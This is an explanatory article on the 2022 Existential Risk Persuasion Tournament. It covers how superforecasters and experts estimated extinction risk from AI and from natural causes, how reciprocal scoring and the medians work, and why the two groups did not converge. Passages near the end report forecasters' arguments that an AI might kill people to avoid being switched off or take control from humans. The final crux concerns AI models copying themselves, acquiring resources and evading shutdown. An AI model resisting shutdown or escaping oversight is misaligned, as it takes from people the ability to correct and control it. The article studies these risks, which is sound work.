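# Superforecasters and domain experts on extinction from AI and from natural causes: the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

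## How the 2022 tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting tournament about how likely humanity is to die out by 2100, and from what causes. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate and useful, ran it from June to October 2022 and published the results in July 2023. The XPT bears on whether artificial intelligence (AI) is more or less likely to end humanity than natural events such as asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes, a question that nobody can settle by counting past cases.

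The tournament collected forecasts from superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record on short-run questions, and from experts on AI and other global risks. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, or about 1 in 260, while the AI experts' median was 3%. For extinction from natural causes, the superforecasters' median was 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000.

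Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the idea dates from the summer of 2021. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published a table of personal estimates in his book *The Precipice*, and many people were citing it. Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock looked for something broader and found scattered figures, with definitions of AI risk that ranged from mild annoyance to extinction. They wanted many people to answer the same carefully worded questions and then debate their answers. According to Morris, who wrote about the project's next steps with FRI, the organisers expected debate to bring the forecasters' probabilities closer together.

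### Who took part

FRI's report counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (A post on the AI forecasts that Hadshar wrote with FRI has the two totals the other way round, but its own table lists answers from 88 superforecasters, which fits only the report's version.)

The word "superforecaster" comes from a contest to predict geopolitical and economic events, which IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began in 2011 as a four-year experiment. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered a team of online volunteers. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) recounts that the team won easily against a field of more than 25,000 forecasters and beat even the agencies' own analysts. Superforecasters were the top 2% of those volunteers, whom Tetlock and Mellers then put to work in teams. Typical questions were who would win a foreign election or what the price of gold would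 be. The superforecasters were accurate on these short-range questions, but Hadshar notes that there is little evidence on whether their accuracy carries over to technical subjects or to forecasts decades ahead.

The 80 experts comprised 32 on AI, 15 "general" experts who study long-run risks to humanity as a whole, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks and 9 on climate. AI had the most because FRI aimed to have experts in each field roughly in proportion to the number of questions on it. FRI wrote to organisations that work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), to academic departments and to research labs in universities and companies. It also advertised through blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied. Two analysts independently sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third rater settled disagreements. The chosen experts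 included well-published AI researchers, graduate students in synthetic biology and generalists from think tanks.

Karger calls the experts a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months on the tournament. The superforecasters also selected themselves, and three told Karger they would not join because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks.

The two groups also had different backgrounds. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has long taken extinction risk seriously. In the previous year, 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk. Participants reported these figures themselves.

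### The four stages

In the first stage each participant worked alone, and submitted forecasts before seeing anybody else's.

FRI then put the participants into online teams made up entirely of either superforecasters or experts. The expert teams mixed fields, so a nuclear specialist might discuss AI with a biologist. Team members read and answered one another's arguments and could revise their forecasts.

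In the third stage, FRI merged each superforecaster team with an expert team. The two groups had formed their views separately and now had to defend them to each other for the first time, which was the "persuasion" in the tournament's name. Everyone could again submit new forecasts.

Finally, each merged team saw the other teams' forecasts and discussions and had one more chance to update. Forecasting closed on 31 October.

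At every stage, participants explained their numerical forecasts in writing, and each team summarized the main arguments its members had made. These explanations, which FRI calls rationales, and the summaries came to more than five million words. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to Clancy (2023), *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, an economic study that relies heavily on the XPT's forecasts. Ordinary expert surveys require far less effort. Karger, who followed the discussions as they happened, found some of them excellent and others more like two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood.

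### What the questions asked

FRI spent about six months on definitions. The XPT defined extinction as all humans dying or the world's population falling below 5,000, and catastrophe as more than 10% of humans dying within a five-year period. For each cause, participants gave the probability that it would bring about such an event by 2030, 2050 and 2100. A world in which AI takes power but leaves billions of people alive did not count as extinction.

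The XPT's "non-anthropogenic" extinction category covers asteroids, comets, supervolcanoes, solar flares and similar events outside human control. It excludes natural diseases, so the 0.0043% figure for natural causes doesn't include the risk of a natural plague. FRI's funders were worried about spreading dangerous information, so the main tournament had no question about extinction from pathogens, natural or engineered. FRI asked about that only in a separate survey afterwards.

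Every participant had to answer the questions about existential risk, including those outside their own field. The 3% for AI is the median for only the 29 AI experts who answered that question. Participants also got a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI experiment would cost by 2024. They could answer more, and some answered all of them. Clancy puts the total at 59 questions, while the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) has 172, presumably because it counts each date separately.

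### Incentives

For the short-run questions, FRI could reward accuracy by comparing forecasts with outcomes. It put money in escrow for bonuses after 2024 and after 2030, and used a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect their best score if they report exactly what they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast for an event that happens gets a penalty of 0.3 squared, or 0.09.

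Rewarding forecasters for accuracy doesn't work for extinction by 2100. A ten-dollar bonus in 78 years is too distant to motivate forecasters, and nobody would be alive to receive it if humanity went extinct. The score would also be uninformative if humanity survived, because forecasts of 3% and 0.38% would receive Brier penalties of 0.0009 and about 0.00001, both close to perfect.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), a paper on how to run such tournaments, proposed to fill the gap with reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting one another's judgments. For each long-run question about existential risk in the XPT, participants gave their own probability, then predicted what the superforecasters would say and what the experts in the relevant field would say. FRI paid for the two predictions.

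The tournament did not pay for the first answer, which is the one the headline medians summarise. FRI's posts describe the long-run forecasts as incentivised, which is only loosely true.

A third kind of reward was for persuasion. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash prizes.

### What reciprocal scoring can and cannot reward

In an invented example, five superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 1% and 20%, so their median is 0.4%. Ruth, an AI expert, believes the chance is 5%, but after listening to superforecasters for weeks, she predicts that their median will be 0.5%. Tom believes the chance is 0.4% and predicts a median of 1%. If the prize shrinks with the square of the distance from the median, Ruth's error of 0.1 percentage points gives a penalty of 0.01, and Tom's error of 0.6 points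 gives a penalty of 0.36. Ruth wins the larger prize, even though Tom's own belief matches the median.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) argues that rewarding forecasters for matching other people's forecasts can give them a reason to seek the truth. Its version is simpler than the XPT's, since each forecaster submits a single number and earns more the closer it is to the median of another team. In one example, Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and they win only if all three agree. Each can lazily answer zero, do a quick search and answer 100 million, or build a serious model and arrive at 500 million. Agreement on any of the three numbers is stable, because anyone who departs from it loses the prize, so all three might settle on zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that one player always does the serious work,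 and expect that serious work will lead everyone to the same answer, then only 500 million can win, and they have to do the work too.

The paper also has a more general model. A forecaster who submits the number *f* is trying to maximise

−α(*f* − θ)² − π(*f* − *m*)² − *C*(*e*)

where θ is the truth, *m* the average of the other forecasts, α the forecaster's own concern for the truth, π the size of the prize and *C*(*e*) the cost of effort *e*. The best choice of *f* is a weighted average of two things, the forecaster's estimate of θ and the forecaster's expectation of *m*. If everyone's evidence is noisy but not slanted in either direction, these coincide, and the forecaster does best to report an honest reading of the evidence. A larger prize then buys more effort.

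This argument depends mostly on the assumption that the evidence isn't slanted. If a whole group leans the same way, a forecaster who knows this can win the prize by predicting the group's biased answer. Karger and colleagues reply that superforecasters have been well calibrated across many subjects, so betting on their bias is a poor strategy. That seems reasonable for elections and oil prices. But in the XPT, the two groups' medians for AI extinction differed almost eightfold, so at least one median was probably some way from the truth, and predicting it correctly paid just as well as predicting an accurate one.

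Private knowledge is another weak point, since people gain nothing by using a fact that won't move anyone else's forecast. The paper's remedy is to use large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. This helps when the fact is in an obscure newspaper article, but would help much less with unpublished results from inside an AI lab. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance, which organisers can make harder by keeping team membership anonymous. The XPT avoids part of the problem by asking separately for each person's own belief, where Ruth can write 5% without penalty, though also without reward.

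Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in a randomised experiment in June 2021. They asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for prizes on the Brier score, a second (the reciprocal scoring group) competed on closeness to a panel of superforecasters, and a third entered a lottery in which accuracy made no difference. On a scale where lower means more accurate, the median scores were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34. Reciprocal scoring therefore did as well as ordinary scoring and clearly better than no incentive, although it did slightly worse than the Brier group on a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates. The result is encouraging for forecasts of everyday quantities a month away, but it provides little evidence about how well the method works for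 rare events in 2100.

Superforecasters earned higher reciprocal scores than experts in the XPT, but Hadshar reports that their whole advantage came from predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, and that the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social circle whose members have spent years discussing forecasts together, so they may have scored higher simply because they know how their colleagues think.

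### Why the headline figures are medians

In the invented group of five above, the median is 0.4% and the mean is 4.3%. Nearly all of that mean comes from the one person who answered 20%. If this person had said 90% instead, the mean would be about 18%, and the median would still be 0.4%. Forecasts of extinction commonly differ by factors of a hundred or more, so the mean depends mostly on the few highest forecasts. Karger and colleagues had used medians in their reciprocal scoring experiments for the same reason.

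The drawback of a median is that it doesn't reflect how high the estimates above it are. The AI experts' median of 3% is the fifteenth of 29 answers in order of size, and it would still be 3% if the fourteen people above it had all answered 50%.

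## What each group predicted for AI and for natural causes

The table gives the median probabilities of extinction from the end of the tournament, as Hadshar lists them.

| Forecasters | Cause of extinction | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters | Nuclear weapons | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Superforecasters | Natural causes | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |
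| Superforecasters | All causes | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |
| AI experts | AI | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median forecast for the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6%, six times the superforecasters' median. The nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons at about 0.5%, roughly seven times the superforecasters' figure.

The two groups agreed on natural causes. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts' median was 0.004%, which he called "virtually identical" to the superforecasters'. He had thought the experts might be gloomier about everything, and this result counts against that. The agreement is not strong independent confirmation of the number, because the XPT had no category for asteroid or volcano specialists and both groups could look up the same published estimates.

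### The gap between the groups on AI

The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters'. It was 37 times as high for extinction by 2050 and about 8 times as high for extinction by 2100, so the groups disagreed most, in relative terms, about the near future. In percentage points, the gap was larger for later dates, at 0.02 points for 2030 and 2.6 points for 2100.

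Which risk divided the groups most also depends on the measure. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the tournament, describes the specialists as more pessimistic, especially about AI. That is right in percentage points, but the widest ratio between the groups' forecasts for 2100 was for engineered pathogens. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives medians for that risk of 1% for biorisk experts and 0.01% for superforecasters, though only seven biorisk experts answered the question in the final survey.

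### AI against natural causes

Superforecasters thought AI was about 88 times as likely as natural causes to make humanity extinct by 2100, and 21 times as likely by 2050. But they thought natural causes, such as an asteroid or supervolcano, were four times as likely as AI to do so by 2030.

Nearly all of this change comes from the AI forecasts. Counting from the start of 2023, the three dates are 8, 28 and 78 years away, and dividing the natural medians by those numbers gives a yearly risk of about 1 in 2 million each time. Superforecasters evidently treated natural risk as constant. Their AI medians imply a yearly risk of about 1 in 8 million up to 2030, 1 in 67,000 from then until 2050, and 1 in 14,000 in the second half of the century. (Subtracting one median from another is only approximate, but the rise is far too steep for that to matter.)

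The AI experts' medians do not cross over in this way. Their forecast of 0.02% for extinction from AI by 2030 is 50 times the superforecasters' forecast for natural causes by that date, and their 3% for AI by 2100 is about 750 times the experts' own forecast for natural causes.

These ratios leave out natural diseases, which FRI covered in separate surveys before and after the tournament. Williams reports that in the later survey, the median forecast for extinction from a natural pathogen by 2100 was 0.0018% among superforecasters and 0.01% among biorisk experts. Adding the superforecasters' figure to their 0.0043% for other natural causes lowers their ratio of AI risk to natural risk from 88 to about 62. For the experts, the ratio falls from 750 to about 210.

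The pathogen estimates were not very stable, since both groups' had been about ten times higher before the tournament. If the superforecasters' median fell by exactly that much, using the earlier median would lower their ratio to about 17. The later, lower estimate fits the literature better. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) considers it very unlikely that a natural pandemic would be the main cause of extinction, and knows of no credible work describing how one could be.

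Disease affects the comparison between AI and natural causes much more for catastrophe than for extinction. Superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.05% chance of one from natural causes, a ratio of 43. They separately gave natural pathogens 1%, and including that makes AI about twice as likely as nature to cause a catastrophe. The AI experts' median for an AI catastrophe was 12%. *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023), a blog post that reproduces figures from FRI's report, gives the experts' figure for natural causes as 0.09%, a ratio of about 130. Adding the biorisk experts' 0.85% for natural pathogens lowers the ratio to 13.

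Dividing each extinction median by the matching catastrophe median roughly shows how likely forecasters thought a catastrophe would be to kill nearly everyone. For superforecasters, this is 18% for AI, 9% for asteroids and other natural causes, 2% for nuclear weapons and 0.2% for natural pathogens. They thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (4% against 2.13%), but gave AI a much higher chance of causing extinction because they expected far more people to survive a nuclear war. The AI experts' figure for AI is similar, at 25%. Most of the eightfold gap between the two groups' forecasts of extinction from AI therefore comes from disagreement about whether an AI catastrophe will happen, rather than how deadly it would be.

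### The forecasters with the best reciprocal scores

Within both groups, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower risks. Hadshar reports medians for the top fifth of each group on this measure. The 16 superforecasters in the top fifth gave a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. The top five AI experts gave a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts.

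Even 0.088% is about 20 times the superforecasters' figure for natural causes. The real ratio may be higher, because the 0.0043% comes from all superforecasters and the top scorers tended to give lower risks generally. For 2050, the figures are close, at 0.002% for AI and 0.0014% for natural causes. Nobody knows whether people who are good at reciprocal scoring are also more accurate over such long periods, and five experts is a very small group, so these medians are best used as a low-end check on the main ones.

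### Evidence on natural extinction

The 0.0043% for natural causes works out at about 1 in 1.8 million per year. Humanity's survival so far provides a limit to compare it with. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the assumption that the risk has been roughly constant. If the yearly rate of extinction is μ, the probability of surviving for *t* years is

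*e*^(−μ*t*)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so a higher risk than that is unlikely but possible. The genus *Homo* has existed for roughly 2 million years, and applying the same one-in-ten standard to that period gives a limit of 1 in 870,000.

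The superforecasters' rate is about half of this last limit, so it is compatible with the record. This is a fairly weak test, because a rate a hundred times lower would fit the record just as well.

One objection is survivorship bias. Only a species that has survived can study its own past, so a long record might merely reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this by supposing that humans must pass some further step, such as developing language or writing, before they can do science. If that step happens by chance at a constant rate, the bias at most roughly doubles the limits, because under a high extinction rate the few species that reached science would mostly have done so quickly, and would have a short history rather than one of 200,000 years. The argument fails if science always takes a fixed period of, say, 195,000 years, because every species able to study its past would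 then have a long record, however dangerous its world. The researchers consider a fixed period implausible, since chance plays some part in almost all biological and cultural change.

Another objection, which ÓhÉigeartaigh takes from the risk researcher Seth Baum, is that modern civilisation has weaknesses that early humans did not. An eruption that hunter-gatherers survived might do more damage to billions of people who depend on harvests and trade. But there are also far more people now, in more places and with better technology. Overall, these changes seem unlikely to make human extinction much more probable, although they could well make lesser disasters so.

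Another approach is to add up the known hazards. Astronomers have tracked about 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a chance of 1 in 120,000 that one will hit Earth in the next century. Over 78 years that is about 0.00065%, which would be 15% of the superforecasters' total if every such impact killed everyone. Most such impacts probably would not, and some researchers think people would survive even an asteroid ten kilometres wide, like the one that struck at the end of the dinosaurs' era. Flood basalts, which are enormous lava flows, begin every 20 to 30 million years, and dangerous supernovae and gamma-ray bursts occur once in 250 to 500 million years. Together these add less than 0.0005% over the same 78 years.

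The risk from supervolcanoes is the most uncertain. Estimates of how often an eruption on the scale of Toba, 74,000 years ago, occurs range from once in 60,000 years to once in 6 million, or a chance of 0.13% to 0.0013% over 78 years. Newer evidence casts doubt on the earlier belief that Toba nearly wiped out humanity, and volcanologists are sceptical that any single eruption could. Reaching 0.0043% from the known hazards requires assuming both that these eruptions are fairly frequent and that a few per cent of them would kill everyone. Comets and unknown hazards would add some risk. The superforecasters' figure looks reasonable, though perhaps on the high side.

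In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimated the risk from all natural causes at 0.01% over a century. Extending the superforecasters' rate to a hundred years gives about 0.0055%. Ord also co-wrote the paper on humanity's survival record, so his estimate is not independent of it. His estimate for AI was 10%, or 26 times the superforecasters'. Some of that difference arises because Ord was estimating existential catastrophe by 2120, which includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. This broader definition would raise the estimate for AI more than the estimate for asteroids, because AI might take control and leave people alive.

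Ord and the superforecasters both put the risk from nuclear weapons roughly ten times above the risk from natural causes (Ord's ratio is 10 and theirs is 17). They differ more on AI, which Ord rates as 100 times riskier than nuclear weapons and the superforecasters rate as 5 times riskier. Hadshar's claim that they agree on the ratios between AI, nuclear and natural risk is therefore only partly true.

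### The lack of a record for AI

No similar calculation is available for AI, because the survival record covers only dangers that earlier humans also faced, and computers date only from the twentieth century. By the one-in-ten standard, surviving a new danger for ten years would rule out only yearly risks above about 21%, and even the 77 years between the first nuclear weapons and the XPT rule out only those above about 3%. The formula also assumes that the risk stays roughly the same, but AI systems change from year to year.

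Humanity's survival record shows how unusual the AI forecasts are. Spread evenly over 78 years, the superforecasters' 0.38% is a yearly risk of about 1 in 20,000. If natural causes had posed that much risk, *Homo sapiens* would have had only about 1 chance in 17,000 of lasting 200,000 years. So even the sceptical group predicted that AI would expose humanity to more danger than it can have faced for most of its history. This isn't a reason to reject the forecast, since new technologies can create new dangers, but the forecast depends entirely on arguments about what AI will be able to do and how people will respond. It is 88 times the superforecasters' figure for natural causes, yet it has no support comparable to the evidence from geology and astronomy for that lower figure.

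### Spread and zeros

Individual forecasts varied widely around the medians. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, pooled the forecasts of superforecasters and experts and converted them to yearly risks. When these are converted back to total risks by 2100, excluding forecasts of zero, the AI forecasts range from about 1 in 1 million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. The forecasts for natural causes range from about 1 in 7 million to 1% between the same percentiles.

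That upper figure of 1% for natural causes means that about one participant in twenty gave a forecast equivalent to a yearly risk of 1 in 7,800 or more. Humanity's survival so far nearly rules out a risk that high. One person's forecast comes to 50%, presumably because of a slip or a misreading of the question. Some of the extreme AI forecasts may be equally careless, but there is no historical record to check them against.

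AI ranks above natural causes under every common way of averaging the pooled forecasts, but the ratio between the two varies a great deal. In yearly terms, it is about 200 with medians, 117 with geometric means (which average the forecasts on a multiplicative scale) and 14 with ordinary means. The ratio of ordinary means is so low mainly because the one forecast of 50% accounts for about 70% of the mean for natural causes. Without that forecast, the ratio would be nearly 50.

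Some participants put the probability of extinction at exactly zero. Grilo found 7 such forecasts among 163 for AI, 9 among 159 for natural causes and 5 among 157 for extinction from any cause. Superforecasters made most of them, including all five for extinction from any cause. If forecasters meant zero literally, no evidence could ever change their minds, and those who gave zero for natural causes would have to believe that a large enough asteroid could never hit Earth. Grilo guesses that they meant "astronomically low". The zeros hardly affect the medians, since removing the seven lowest of 163 answers moves the median by only three or four places. But they suggest that some skilled forecasters were not distinguishing carefully between very small probabilities.

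The superforecasters' totals raise a similar doubt. FRI asked separately about extinction from all causes, and the superforecasters' median was 1% by 2100. Their medians for AI, nuclear weapons, natural causes, engineered pathogens and natural pathogens add up to about 0.47%. By 2050, the medians for AI, nuclear weapons and natural causes add up to 0.04%, against a total of 0.3%. Medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for the total, and the forecasters may have allowed for other causes, but it is hard to see which others they thought so dangerous.

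### Odds instead of percentages

The most worrying evidence about small probabilities comes from FRI's online survey of several hundred members of the public. Their median answers were 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause, close to the tournament's own figures. FRI then asked the same people again, but this time gave them the known odds of eight or ten rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked for odds instead of percentages. The medians fell to 1 in 30 million for AI and 1 in 15 million for all causes, a drop of nearly six orders of magnitude.

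The survey changed the answer format and the list of examples at the same time. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when FRI removed the lowest examples from the list in a follow-up, several people picked the lowest number still on it. They may have been badly calibrated, or they may only have meant that the risk was very low, in which case neither the percentages nor the odds measure a real belief. Karger also recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about extinction from AI and put the chance at about 15%.

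FRI had not tried this on superforecasters or experts when Karger described it in 2024. An FRI employee, giving a personal opinion, expected a weaker effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already thought about the risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but an effect much smaller than a factor of 600,000 could still be very large. If asking for odds had lowered the superforecasters' median for AI by a factor of only 100 and left their median for natural causes unchanged, the AI median would have been the lower of the two.

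Superforecasters and experts both gave medians of around 0.004% for natural causes, which is some reassurance that they were clearly able to write very small numbers when they thought the evidence called for them. The public's answers of 2% and 5% may just have meant "small", but this is harder to believe of people who wrote 0.38% for AI and 0.0043% for natural causes after months of discussion. Still, known rates of asteroid strikes and eruptions would have helped keep the natural forecasts stable whatever the format, and forecasters had no such rates for AI. A change of wording could therefore move the AI median much more than the natural one. Until somebody tests this on forecasters like those in the XPT, the ratio of 88 should be treated as very rough.

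### Where participants would put extra resources

The two groups were closer on how to prioritize the risks. In surveys at the start and end of the tournament, FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 additional researchers among efforts to prevent different catastrophes. Hadshar reports that superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share each time.

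FRI also asked them to divide $50 billion as if nobody were yet spending anything on these risks. The experts again put AI first in both surveys, as did the superforecasters in the opening one. In the closing survey, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second, which matches their forecasts of catastrophe. Hadshar suggests that they thought nuclear risk deserved more money in total, but that AI was receiving too small a share of existing spending.

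## Why neither group moved the other

When two well-informed people learn that their estimates differ eightfold, each has some reason to suspect a mistake and move towards the other. The XPT gave its participants four months to do this and paid prizes for the most useful comments. Yet Karger and colleagues report in their journal article that neither side materially changed the other's views.

The researchers would find it puzzling that neither group persuaded the other if the participants were ideal Bayesian reasoners, who revise a belief in proportion to the strength of each new piece of evidence. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on questions whose outcomes were too far off for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. To support this, they found that the participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts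 for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be.

The overestimates suggest that these participants misjudged the people they were debating. The extreme long-run forecasts are weaker evidence, because anyone who expects dangerous AI to arrive in several decades would make similar forecasts. Neither finding explains why the superforecasters were not persuaded.

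The payments may also have mattered. FRI did not pay for participants' own long-run forecasts, so participants who came to agree with the other side earned nothing by changing their forecasts.

### The teams' arguments

Hadshar collected the main arguments about AI from the teams' written summaries. The teams disagreed first about whether sufficiently advanced AI would exist by 2100. Doubters thought that making existing systems larger might stop improving them, so further progress would need new breakthroughs. They also pointed out that earlier predictions of human-level AI had failed. Others replied that recent progress had been faster than forecasters expected and might well continue.

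Participants also disagreed about whether an AI could leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand belong to tribes without outside contact. Another team thought an AI would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers than to exterminate the world's raccoons. Those who doubted that an AI could kill so many people also argued that armed forces would fight back. The other side listed engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains and technologies not yet invented as possible means, and argued that an AI might need to succeed only once.

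Some forecasters saw no reason for an AI to want people dead, and suggested it might look for resources in space instead. Their opponents answered that it would not need to be hostile. It might kill people to stop them from switching it off, use up resources they need to live, or cool the planet to suit its own machinery.

Finally, the teams disagreed about whether people would hand over control to AI. Sceptics expected governments to regulate AI and operators to keep it away from critical systems, because the danger would be obvious. Others expected people to give AI control for the sake of efficiency, and doubted that safety research would advance as fast as AI. They added that people would have little time to react if AI improved very suddenly.

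The groups disagreed mainly about whether an AI catastrophe would happen, so the argument about remote survivors cannot explain most of the gap between them.

### Criticisms of the tournament

Several participants blamed fatigue. They had been forecasting for months by the time FRI merged the teams, and FRI no longer required them to post in the forum. One superforecaster recalled that the discussions had mostly stopped being productive after a couple of weeks, although they went on for nearly three months. FRI had also asked participants to cover at least 15 questions each, which left less time for the central disagreements about AI. About 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out.

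Some people who said they had taken part gave harsher accounts in blog comments. One described a teammate who believed that humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. Another reported that someone predicted fewer than 100 more people would ever be born. A third, though, thought the best discussions came in the later stages. Careless teammates are unlikely to persuade anybody, even if a few careless answers barely affect a median.

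Many of the experts came from the effective altruism community, and people willing to spend four months on such a project may be more open to unusual ideas than most experts are. A broader sample of experts might have produced a median below 3%. The makeup of the sample helps explain why the groups started so far apart, but it explains why they didn't converge only if the experts' long involvement with the subject had made their views harder to change.

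FRI's background material may have influenced the experts too. It listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%, and some experts may have been reluctant to give a very different number. The superforecasters had the same list, however, and gave much lower estimates.

Evaluators for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, asked for more statistical measures and inference in FRI's report. The Unjournal's AI-assisted comparison suggests that the journal article did not add them. This matters most for the experts' 3% median, which comes from only 29 people.

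Other critics thought the superforecasters knew too little about AI. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues quote the blogger Scott Alexander, who suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before and could not absorb them in a couple of months alongside a dozen other questions. The superforecaster who complained about the length of the discussions found that many of his colleagues saw recent progress in AI as hype, like earlier waves that had ended in disappointment. He did make headway with one person, who found it mysterious how an AI could ever understand cause and effect, by pointing him to work on causation by the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

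Limited knowledge of AI probably mattered, though extinction from AI is only partly a technical question. It also depends on how governments and armies would respond, and AI researchers have no special expertise in that.

Karger offered Rodriguez and Harris a more general explanation. He told them that participants who rated one risk high tended to rate the others high. Participants may have had different views about how fragile the world is, or how well regulation works. A low opinion of institutions fits the results better than general pessimism, because it would raise forecasts for AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens without affecting forecasts for asteroids.

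### The 2023 follow-up

FRI tried to separate these explanations in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had all put extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended many of them.

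The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse, beginning before 2100, that kept world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. This is somewhat broader than the XPT's definition of extinction, but both exclude an AI takeover that many people survive. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected to this focus because he shared the concerned group's view of extremely bad outcomes in general but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely.

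The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with specialists, including one from the AI company DeepMind. Participants debated in an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with a member of the other group, where the two had to summarize each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

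After eight weeks, the sceptics' median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. The highest forecast among the sceptics was then 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%, so the two groups' forecasts still did not overlap.

The debate caused little of even this small movement. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. Only one gave a reason resembling an argument from the project, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

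Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible reasons for the disagreement: poor engagement, different expectations for the years up to 2030, different expectations for the longer run, and differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

The researchers found moderate evidence against poor engagement as the reason neither group persuaded the other. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched the other group's own account. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that critics can always say people should have engaged more, but that he saw no sign that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement.

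This is fair, although the project was not a good test of what went wrong in the XPT. FRI chose the 22 people because they disagreed strongly, and such people may be harder to persuade than a typical participant. Rosenberg and colleagues also acknowledge that listing an opponent's arguments takes less understanding than seeing why the opponent finds them convincing.

Adversarial collaborations change some minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% of responses were that beliefs had changed, 24% that they had not, and 41% that it was complicated. But those scholars often had results from new joint studies to consider, while FRI's participants had mainly each other's arguments.

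### The search for cruxes

To test whether the groups disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for cruxes, mostly events that might happen by 2030 and would change people's forecasts for 2100. They and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants then made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of these and hour-long forecasts on four questions. For each one, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would consider existential catastrophe if it happened.

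The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as METR (then called ARC Evals), would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%.

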